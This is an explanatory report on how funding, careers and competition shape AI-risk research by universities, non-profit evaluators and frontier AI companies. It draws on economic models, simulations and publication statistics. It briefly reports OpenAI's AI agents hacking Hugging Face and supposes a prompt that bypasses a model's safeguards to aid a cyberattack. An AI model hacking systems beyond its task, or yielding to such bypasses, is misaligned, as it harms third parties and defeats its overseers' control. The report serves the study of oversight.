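# How incentives shape what academics, advocacy groups and companies do about AI risk

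## Who works on AI risk and what rewards them

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will harm people through error, misuse, or behaviour their makers did not intend. Concerns range from biased hiring software to the loss of human control over very capable machines. University researchers, non-profit organisations and frontier AI companies do most of the work on AI risk outside government. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models. All three groups do public-interest work, meaning research, safety measures or advocacy that they present as protecting people in general, whoever pays for it.

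A university department working on AI risk also needs papers and grants, an advocacy group needs donations and an audience, and a company needs revenue. These needs create incentives, which are rewards or penalties that make one course of action more attractive than another. Whether such incentives distort public-interest work is an old question in medicine and tobacco research, and a newer one in AI.

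### The three groups

*Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025) describes the pressures on each group side by side. Its seven authors come from universities, government, companies and non-profits, and work in trust and safety, the study of how people use online services to hurt others. They draw on their working experience, so the paper describes typical pressures but doesn't measure them.

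**University researchers** draw their salaries from universities and most of their research money from grants, which are hard to win. The US National Science Foundation generally funds fewer than 30% of applications. Tenure and promotion depend on how many papers a researcher publishes, how prestigious the journals are and how often others cite the work, which creates publication pressure. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out that university rankings add to this pressure by pushing whole institutions towards quantity in publishing.

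Academics usually have little more access to a commercial model than customers do. Chesterman and Loy attribute this partly to money. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. By 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models. Researchers at poorer universities often rely on free versions of commercial systems, which the owner can restrict or withdraw. Academics can publish, teach, and pursue awkward questions with more protection than most employees have, but they cannot change a product. Peer review can take months or years, although researchers can share their work sooner as preprints, which are papers released before or without review.

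**Non-profits** include campaign groups, which try to change laws or company conduct through public pressure; think tanks, which write policy analysis for officials; and third-party evaluators, which test a company's models or review its safety claims from outside the company. Most of their money comes from individual donors and foundations, and some comes from governments and industry. Menking and colleagues list press coverage and new grants as measures of success for non-profit researchers, and add that funders expect several reports a year. Advocacy, such as leading a boycott, brings in attention and donations, which can discourage staff from projects that consider every side fairly. Non-profits are therefore subject to attention economics, the competition for limited public attention, which rewards messages for spreading as well as for being true.

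Campaign groups and think tanks see roughly what the public sees. Evaluators see more, on terms that they negotiate with the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

- With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
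- White-box access opens the whole system and lets the evaluator retrain it.

In January 2026, evaluators often had only black-box access and a few days to work. Two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such limited access raises the chance of a false negative, in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

Some evaluators have since begun working inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the non-profit METR office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed in November with a more restricted arrangement for four outside organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who said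 that none of the four could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. An evaluator's influence depends mainly on what it may publish and whom it can persuade inside the company.

**Frontier AI companies** get their money from investors and customers. Their researchers earn salaries, bonuses and often shares, and Menking and colleagues report that promotion in the technology industry tends to follow measurable effects on products or revenue. These researchers have the most access to training data, unreleased models and records of use. They can also have the most effect, since one change to a product can reach billions of people. In exchange, they accept confidentiality agreements, research agendas set by managers,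 and pressure not to publish findings that could hurt the firm. Companies also make safety commitments, which are public promises to test, secure, report on, delay or pause their AI systems. Often only employees can tell whether the company is keeping these promises.

These groups overlap. Some researchers hold joint appointments at a university and a company, and many move between sectors during their careers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes scientists who spend years at companies publishing from data that nobody else could use, then return to universities and edit and review for leading journals. People who leave a company may keep their shares in it. One foundation may fund a university laboratory, an evaluator and a campaign group that appear to be independent of one another.

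Such ties create conflicts of interest, in which someone with a duty to judge fairly would gain from a particular verdict. A conflict of interest does not imply that the verdict is biased. Accenture, for example, has agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays it. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic listed independence among the requirements for evaluators and said that they should hold no equity in the company they assess.

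Critics have conflicts of interest too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) attacks the OpenAI scheme and discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The lawsuit is a reason to check the article, but the public radio report supports its main complaint by describing similar limits on access.

Many conflicts go undeclared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's list of funded researchers and fellows, but found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged the company's funding. The comparison is rough, since some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers. They also found papers that named an industry funder but declared no competing interests, which is stronger evidence. They attribute this to the habits of the field and do not allege concealment.

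### Incentive, conduct and harm

People arguing about motives in AI often conflate three claims: that a person or organization has an incentive, that the incentive changed what they did, and that the change harmed the public. A critic who shows that a safety researcher owns company shares has established only the first.

In one case from social media research, evidence of harm had to meet a stricter standard than evidence of benefit. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta used a looser threshold of 0.1 in a study of benefits to users' well-being. In studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, the team made the test stricter to account for the number of outcomes it had examined.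 One result was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. This correction raised the result's p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the team did not count it as significant, though it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study.

Meta had an incentive to find benefits and no harms. The uneven thresholds are consistent with that incentive changing its conduct, but they do not prove it, because academics helped lead the election studies and correcting for many outcomes is ordinary good practice. Proving it would require a comparison with what similar researchers do without Meta's money. Showing that the public was harmed would also require evidence that lawmakers or users relied on the findings and were worse off for it.

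The last step can also fail because the incentive favors the public interest. A company that loses customers after a security failure has a selfish reason to prevent the next one. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) says that industry's incentives can, but need not, match the public interest.

### How incentives reach the work

The most familiar effect of incentives is that people change their behaviour, by dropping a topic, softening a sentence or not publishing a result. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

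Incentives can also work through selection, in which institutions choose people who already hold convenient views, so nobody has to change their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how drug companies funded and promoted heart researchers whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs, which treat irregular heartbeats, were safe and effective. The money helped some of these researchers rise to prominence. Philosophers of science use the term industrial selection for cases where a funder shifts a body of research by backing honest scientists whose methods already tend to give the results it wants. Similar selection can happen outside industry. A donor who fears catastrophe from AI will tend to fund people who fear it too, and a campaign group will tend to hire them.

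The third route is the hardest to detect, because some questions never get funded. Chesterman and Loy note, for example, that research on rare diseases and on languages with little digital text struggles to compete inside companies with projects that make money. Universities ought to take up such questions, but the cost of AI research makes that harder each year.

These differences affect which remedies work. Whistleblower protection helps people under pressure to keep quiet, but it doesn't help when a question goes unstudied because no one was hired to ask it.

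### One flaw, three employers

Suppose a researcher discovers a way of wording requests that bypasses a popular commercial model's safeguards and gets the model to help plan a cyberattack. What happens next depends a good deal on who employs the researcher.

University researchers who test a company's AI model for safety problems may breach its terms of service. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the terms of leading AI companies prohibit much outside safety research, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and researchers who try risk a ban or legal action. *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* reports that some researchers fear such reprisals for doing the work or for releasing what they find. The security firm HackerOne has improved protection somewhat by drawing up a voluntary safe harbour (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise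 not to sue good-faith researchers, but it doesn't bind any others.

Academics who fear a ban have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw, but pressure to publish pushes them towards a fast and striking paper, perhaps before the company has fixed the flaw. A department that hires on citations will probably already have more people who find new flaws than people who patiently recheck old ones. Perhaps nobody at the university will ever propose to study why the model has the flaw, because that would take internal access that no grant can buy.

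*At a donor-funded evaluator*, the researcher may see more of the model but has signed an agreement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Terms vary widely. Anthropic has three levels of access and requires evaluators to get its permission to publish only at the lowest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI may ask another evaluator, Apollo Research, to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

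Evaluators want to be invited back, even when their contract is generous. In the summer of 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had come to hack the software company Hugging Face. They told Reuters that they had edited the tone and emphasis of their report after OpenAI commented on it, and that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. They also said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. This is unusually direct evidence that an incentive changed behaviour, but it doesn't show that the change did harm. The two groups may have been right that a harsher report would have deprived the public of later investigations. Selection also plays a part, because the companies choose which evaluators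 to let in. A flaw may get no follow-up if it falls outside the agreed scope or the donor's interests.

A researcher at an AI company can talk directly to the people who are able to fix the model. The company's response then depends largely on how much the fix would cost. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that firms tend to be open about problems they can afford to fix and to hide those they can't, as asbestos producers did. If a small update is enough, the company may well serve the public faster than any outsider could. If the only solution is to withdraw a profitable model, acting on the researcher's findings could disrupt the launch schedule and lower the value of the researcher's own shares.

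Speaking to outsiders is also risky. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts. The three say the company punished them for outspokenness or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The public evidence does not show who is right. The three wrote in a letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that the affair may have left former colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, that fear would affect what the remaining staff report, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Less visibly, people who object to building such models decline jobs or leave, so those who remain are less likely to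 object. Companies may also never assign a team to a flaw that has no profitable fix.

### The evidence and its weak points

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether incentives like these have changed conduct or harmed anyone.

- Economic models work out what self-interested people would do under stated assumptions, and their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions.
- Counts of papers show what researchers published and who paid, but they miss the work that nobody published or began.
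- Audits of safety promises depend heavily on documents that the companies choose to release.
- Company histories follow decisions closely, but the cases are few and each has several possible causes.
- Political and funding records show who gave money to whom, and seldom what the money changed.
- News analyses and experiments can show which messages get attention, but not easily whether that attention alters policy.
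- Surveys and interviews record what people are willing to say about themselves, which may leave out influences that they have not noticed.

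## What economic models predict about honesty and promises

Economic models are useful for studying AI companies and researchers because the records that might reveal their motives are often confidential. A model can show that a reward is strong enough to produce bad conduct, sometimes even among honest people, but determining whether it did so in a real case requires other evidence.

### Races that reward cutting safety

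*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

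A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers s slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, and with n equal teams the chance of that is 1 ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so that s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n. Each therefore chooses

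s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is more than 1. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the danger in this model. Knowing how close rivals are also raises it, though this is less obvious. A leader can be careful when its nearest rival is far behind, but drops most precautions when it sees one close behind. With enmity at 1, a team that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

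Each team in this race decides once and cannot respond to the others, whereas AI companies release models repeatedly and adjust to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high, they can hold back without a government telling them to, and a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable.

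In between, either restraint or racing can last. With the figures from one of their examples, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.40 if both held back and 0.345 if both raced, relative to their starting profits. But a firm with a small lead would earn only 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, so neither wants to slow down first.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. Their result differs from the one about knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* because their firms can retaliate. In the single race that *Racing to the Precipice* models, learning that a rival is close only adds to the temptation to cut corners. When the race continues, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, so each has less to gain from speeding up. A firm that can hide its progress until release has time to build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and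 Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten that time.

Their result relies on firms fearing the disaster and being able to make it less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe that would hit both rivals cancels out when each compares moving first with waiting, so fear of it gives neither a reason to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, argues that self-interest could lead both to pause. The outcome depends largely on whether one side's restraint makes everyone safer, because if the rival would cause the disaster anyway, a side that holds back gives up the prize and is no safer.

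Outside pressure can change whether a company tests carefully or cuts corners. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, sets out this decision as a table of payoffs. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both test carefully and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 12 and the careful company earns nothing. Each company then earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both tested carefully than if neither did.

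Now suppose that courts, regulators or customers take 3 from any company that cuts corners, which lowers its payoffs from 12 and 4 to 9 and 1. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, being careful pays when

10p > 9p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 50%. So a modest penalty makes trust between rivals matter, where before it made no difference. A penalty above 4 would make care the better choice even for a company that expected its rival to cheat.

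Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- The companies gain more when all of them are careful.
- A company loses less if it turns out to be the only careful one.
- A company gains less by exploiting a rival's caution.
- Everyone loses more if all of them cut corners.

They attribute the better record of industries such as pharmaceuticals mainly to liability, regulation and customer pressure. These are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Their argument assumes that being first is valuable, but they acknowledge that it may not be, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

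### Promises and penalties

A company could also try to reassure the public with a safety commitment, such as a promise to delay a dangerous model. A company that cared only about money would keep it if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a delay would cost the company 2 billion dollars, and outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out if it doesn't delay. To deter this, the penalty must be more than 10 billion dollars, because 20% of 10 billion is 2 billion. The penalty can include fines, compensation, lost customers and the cost of replacing staff who leave in protest. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty of just over 4 billion would be enough.

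Delay weakens a penalty. If the company discounts future losses by 10% a year and expects to pay five years later, the penalty has to rise from 10 billion to about 16 billion dollars. There is also a limit to what a company can pay, and Askell and colleagues point out that this may lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophic risks. If the company in the example could lose at most 6 billion dollars, no penalty would work at a 20% chance of detection, and monitors would have to catch more than one breach in three.

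The calculation can also change after the company makes its promise. The delay might have cost only 100 million dollars at the time, so a penalty of 500 million would have been enough to deter a breach. If the market grows and the cost rises to 2 billion, the promise is no longer a credible commitment, meaning one that its maker still has reason to keep when keeping it becomes costly. This can happen even if the managers were sincere when they made the promise.

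Industries sometimes try to enforce such promises themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect nuclear plants. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

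This arithmetic assumes that everyone can recognise a breach. If a company promises to test a model "adequately", people can disagree about whether it kept the promise, so it may escape the penalty even if outsiders know exactly what testing it did. The arithmetic also leaves out conscience. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating companies as if they did could make it true. Still, if the penalty is too small to deter a breach, the public is relying on the goodwill of whoever runs the company at the time.

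### Signals that only a safe firm can afford

A company's goodwill is hard to see, but people can look for costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy actor can manage and an untrustworthy one would find too burdensome to imitate. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. A degree can be evidence of ability even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that less able workers find it harder to earn.

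An inspection could work in the same way for AI companies. Suppose that it costs a safe firm 1, mostly in staff time, and an unsafe firm 6, because the unsafe firm must also repair or explain the problems inspectors find. Passing wins public trust, which is worth 4 to either firm. The safe firm gains 3 by accepting and the unsafe firm loses 2, so only the safe firm accepts. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a firm's safety from its decision to accept, even before they read the inspectors' report.

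Accepting inspection distinguishes the safe firm from the unsafe one only if the value of trust lies between their two costs. If a large government contract raised that value to 7, the unsafe firm, whose cost is 6, would gain 1 by accepting, and acceptance would no longer distinguish them. A weak inspection has a similar effect. If evaluators get only a few days of black-box access, the unsafe firm's cost might fall to 2, and both firms would then invite them in.

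Companies may well not know which type they are. Askell and colleagues note that even people who understand a system's technical details may find its safety very hard to measure. An overconfident firm could accept an inspection in good faith and still be dangerous. A small, careful firm might refuse because it can't spare the staff, so a refusal doesn't prove that a firm is dangerous.

### How careers select for weak methods

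University researchers rarely benefit directly from a false result, but they can benefit from publishing quickly. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates how this affects research methods over many academic generations. One hundred laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. No laboratory cheats or decides to lower its standards. Laboratories can publish new positive findings but not new negative ones. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds another, which copies its methods with small random changes.

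Smaldino and McElreath give figures for a careful and a careless laboratory, both of which detect 80% of true effects. The careless one works faster and makes more false discoveries. On average, 100 rounds of research would produce the following:

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Studies begun | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis looks true | 5% | 20% |
| True findings published | 5.0 | 6.1 |
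| False findings published | 2.8 | 13.8 |

The careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many papers as the careful one, but 69% of its papers are wrong, compared with 36% of the careful laboratory's. It also publishes slightly more true findings, though readers can't tell which ones are true. If universities reward the number of papers, the careless laboratory's students get the jobs and its methods spread.

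Repeating published studies did not solve the problem. In one version, a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the paper had earned. Standards still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and the most successful laboratories came from this group.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, standards still decline, but there is a period when nearly all studies are replications, most of them careless.

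The model's assumption about where hypotheses come from is more fragile. Laboratories draw them at random, so extra effort never helps anyone choose a better question. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) simulated laboratories that could raise the share of their hypotheses that were true from 1% towards 25% by working harder on theory. Careful research could then survive, because a laboratory that cut its effort tested more false ideas and had fewer positive results to publish. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort did not help. Careless science also remained a stable outcome, so a field that started with low enough standards could keep them.

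Real universities are more varied than either model. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge quality, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards high. They also collected 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time. The pattern fits their account, but ignorance of statistics could also explain it.

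AI could make the problem worse by making papers easier to produce. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who can either explore uncertain questions or write whatever reviewers tend to accept. Reviewers can check the work carefully or go by superficial signs of quality. More formulaic papers make careful checking more tiring, and superficial checking makes formulaic papers more rewarding. The community can therefore settle into either exploration and careful review or formulaic papers and superficial review. The effect of a small reform may fade, while a larger but temporary one, such as paying for careful reviews, can push the community past a tipping point and have a lasting effect. Liu and colleagues base these conclusions on illustrative numbers and do not claim to forecast any real conference.

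Both models assume that researchers care only about their own rewards. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) adds concern for the quality of the literature. In its model, authors can volunteer for a lottery that rejects some papers at random before review, which gives reviewers more time for the rest. The benefit depends on how much researchers care about the literature, which can't be determined from a model. When authors gave 90% of the weight to their own publications, the scheme achieved almost none of its possible benefit. When they gave 90% to the quality of the literature, it achieved more than 80%.

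### How a sponsor can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Competition between laboratories is easier to exploit when someone outside the university can pay for extra output. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces the history behind the heart-drug case described earlier. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might save lives, was cautious about the drugs, and his colleagues tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks rather than years.

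The manufacturers funded the faster method. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began stricter tests, they cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and went on to write textbooks and advise regulators. His views on method were the same as before he was funded. A large trial published in 1989 found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

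Such industrial selection can change a field's findings without anyone cheating or changing their mind. Suppose 100 research groups study whether a product is harmful and publish one paper each. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time. Together they publish 30 + 10 = 40 papers that find harm, or 40% of the total. A sponsor then triples the output of the groups that find harm less often, so they publish 150 papers, 30 of which find harm. The field now has 60 such papers out of 200, or 30%.

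Holman and Bruner simulated a richer version with 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug was in fact worse than no treatment, but some researchers' methods made it look good. A company paid for more trials by these researchers, and newcomers tended to adopt the methods of the most productive researchers. Even small amounts of funding made the community less likely to reach the right answer. If everyone used the same method, the company could not favor some methods over others, and its funding did not have this effect.

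Public funding can make matters worse. Suppose, in the example above, a government agency pays for 100 more papers and gives the money to the most productive groups, which are the ones the sponsor already supports. The share of papers finding harm falls again, from 30% to about 27%. If the agency instead spreads the money evenly across all 100 groups, the share rises to 33%. Holman and Bruner propose that public funders ignore sponsored work when they judge productivity.

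Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that funders could do this, since researchers often fail to disclose who pays them. They also object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance which researchers will produce favorable results. In their own simulation, the company has to learn this from results, and it still misleads the field. Adding a second funder that chose projects at random seemed to counteract the bias.

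A shift in the share of papers that find harm is a reason to compare the methods, but it doesn't show which method is right. If the groups that rarely find harm have the better method, the sponsor's money has made the literature more accurate. The same arithmetic applies when a foundation that fears AI triples the output of researchers who tend to find danger.

A sponsor may be able to mislead policymakers without funding research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates propagandists who either produce biased studies or pass on only the convenient results of independent scientists. Passing on selected results was in important ways more effective, especially when the scientific community was large and the question difficult. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies also control the data that scientists need. These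 companies can therefore choose whom to help with access as well as with money.

### Why people trust non-profits

If commercial money can distort a field, a non-profit, which has no owners, seems a safer source of advice. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made the classic argument for this in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Sometimes buyers can't judge what they are paying for, as when a donor pays to send food to strangers in another country. The owners of an ordinary company could deliver less and keep the difference. A non-profit can't legally distribute its profits to the people who control it, so they have less reason to cheat.

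AI safety testing has the same problem. Suppose a client pays 12 for an evaluation and can't tell thorough work, which costs the evaluator 10, from superficial work, which costs 4. The owners of a commercial evaluator make 2 if the work is thorough and 8 if it is superficial. A non-profit that did superficial work would also have 8 left over, but its directors couldn't take it as profit.

The main objection to relying on non-profit status is that the ban on distributing profit removes only one motive. A non-profit's managers could still spend a surplus on higher salaries, a bigger staff or a publicity campaign. An evaluator may want another contract, and a campaign group may lose donations if it announces that a danger was smaller than it had thought. Staff may want influence, or the respect of colleagues who all share one view of AI. Hansmann's argument is a reason to worry less about skimping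 for profit, but non-profit status offers little protection against an organisation that does thorough work and exaggerates the results.

### Four conditions for credible protection

Taken together, the models suggest four conditions that make it reasonable to trust someone who claims to protect the public from AI risk.

- **Access to the facts.** A protector who can't see what a company is doing has little chance of catching a broken promise. If the chance of detection in the earlier example fell from 20% to 10%, the necessary penalty would double to 20 billion dollars. Poor access also makes an inspection cheap for an unsafe firm to pass.

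- **Little to gain from a false verdict.** The gain might be money, but it could also be a publication, a grant or public attention. False alarms count as well as false reassurance. Good character is not enough, because the research models produce misleading results from honest people. It matters more that the protector's income and status don't depend on which answer it gives.

- **Power to act on the finding.** Companies in a race may understand the danger perfectly well and continue anyway. Someone has to be able to delay a release, impose a cost or persuade a person who can. An evaluator without legal powers may still meet this condition if it can publish its findings and a regulator or large customer will respond.

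- **Someone able to check and penalise the protector.** The rule about promises applies to watchdogs too. Suppose that an evaluator would earn 1 million dollars in repeat business by approving a dangerous model, and that there is a 10% chance of anyone rechecking its work. It needs to stand to lose more than 10 million dollars. A small organisation may not have that much, so frequent rechecking is likely to be more useful than a large fine.

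These conditions can conflict. A company that grants access can usually withdraw it, which gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable. Companies have a reason to lobby a regulator that can block their products, and this can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the industry instead of the public. However, different organisations can meet different conditions. An evaluator with good access could report to a regulator with legal powers, while academics who depend on neither recheck the evidence.

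## Counts of papers: what academic careers reward

In simulations, laboratories that compete to publish the most papers drift towards careless methods. Career incentives might also steer real academics towards some questions about AI risk and away from others. Counts of published papers can show whether research is lopsided in this way, but it takes more evidence to show that careers are the cause, because difficulty, cost and honest disagreement can have the same effect.

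### More papers, and many more authors

AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, where volunteers review each paper over a few months. One of the largest is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions to that year's meeting, of which 5,355 were accepted, and 11,603 submissions the year before.

Unofficial figures for the 2027 meeting are far higher. 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, a report for *China Science Daily*, puts submissions above 60,000 at the stage when authors had sent in only abstracts. Hiemstra (2026) also gives 60,000 in a social media post. That is more than the conference had received in all its earlier years combined.

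Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divided the number of AI papers by the number of university faculty in the field and found that output per person had doubled in a decade, to more than 4.5 papers a year. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show that everyone now publishes more.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, reached a different answer by counting all authors. They used three sets of computer science records from 2010 to 2025: preprints on the arXiv repository, formal publications, and submissions to ICLR. They split each paper equally among its authors, so that someone who writes a paper with three colleagues gets a quarter of it. The total number of papers then has exactly two parts:

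papers = number of authors × average papers per author

Between 2022 and 2025, the increase in the number of authors explained 98.9% of the growth in preprints. The share would have been 100% if the average number of preprints per author had stayed the same. When Li and colleagues credited each paper only to its first author, the share was still 91.1%.

The steady average hides a large turnover of people:

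| Authors of computer science preprints | Number | Papers each in 2021 | Papers each in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | none |
| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | none | 0.33 |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | none | 0.49 |

People who published in both years raised their output by 41%. The overall average barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49 papers each, because there were many newcomers who published only a third of a paper each.

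Not all continuing authors benefited. Li and colleagues sorted authors into twenty groups by how much they had published from 2018 to 2020, then followed the continuing authors in each group. Output became more unequal in every group. Among those who had ranked in the top 5% for first-author papers, a minority of very productive people raised average output by about a third, while the median stayed at two papers a year. Li and colleagues therefore advise hiring committees and funders against raising their expectations for everyone.

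The two studies, which share an author, Bingsheng He, can be reconciled. A professor who takes on more students can put his or her name on more papers each year, even if nobody in the laboratory writes any faster. Teams have also grown, from an average of 2.6 authors per preprint in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025. Over the same period, the average author went from appearing on 1.5 papers a year to 2.4, but if credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors, the average author's output fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50. So CVs are getting longer partly because more people share each paper.

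Publication pressure can be strong even when the average is flat, because it can also bring in authors who would not otherwise have published. 侯's report describes this happening in China. Han Xiaoguang, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, interviewed an undergraduate who was first author of a paper submitted to ICLR. The student struggled to explain what problem the paper addressed or what was new in it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had finished the experiments in two months because classmates were already submitting papers. Another student, who had sent more than 300 emails to possible supervisors, told 侯 that his reasons for doing research were purely practical.

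In October 2026 Han and more than 100 other academics called on universities to stop judging applicants for graduate study by how many papers they had. Some students replied angrily that professors who had signed had already rejected them. One signatory, Xue Tianfan, recalled aiming for three papers at top conferences as a student because he had heard that a leading North American university expected it. He later learned that his supervisor had no such rule. Believing that committees count papers can therefore change what students do, even when the belief is wrong. These accounts are few and concern computer science in general, but they link the reward to behavior more directly than any total of papers can.

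### Why attacks outnumber defences

AI security is the part of AI risk research where someone has counted what academics choose to study. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), Zhang separates attack research, which finds or demonstrates ways to exploit a system's weaknesses, from defence research, which looks for ways to prevent, detect or limit such attacks. For example, finding a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is attack research, and building a filter that blocks the prompt is defence research.

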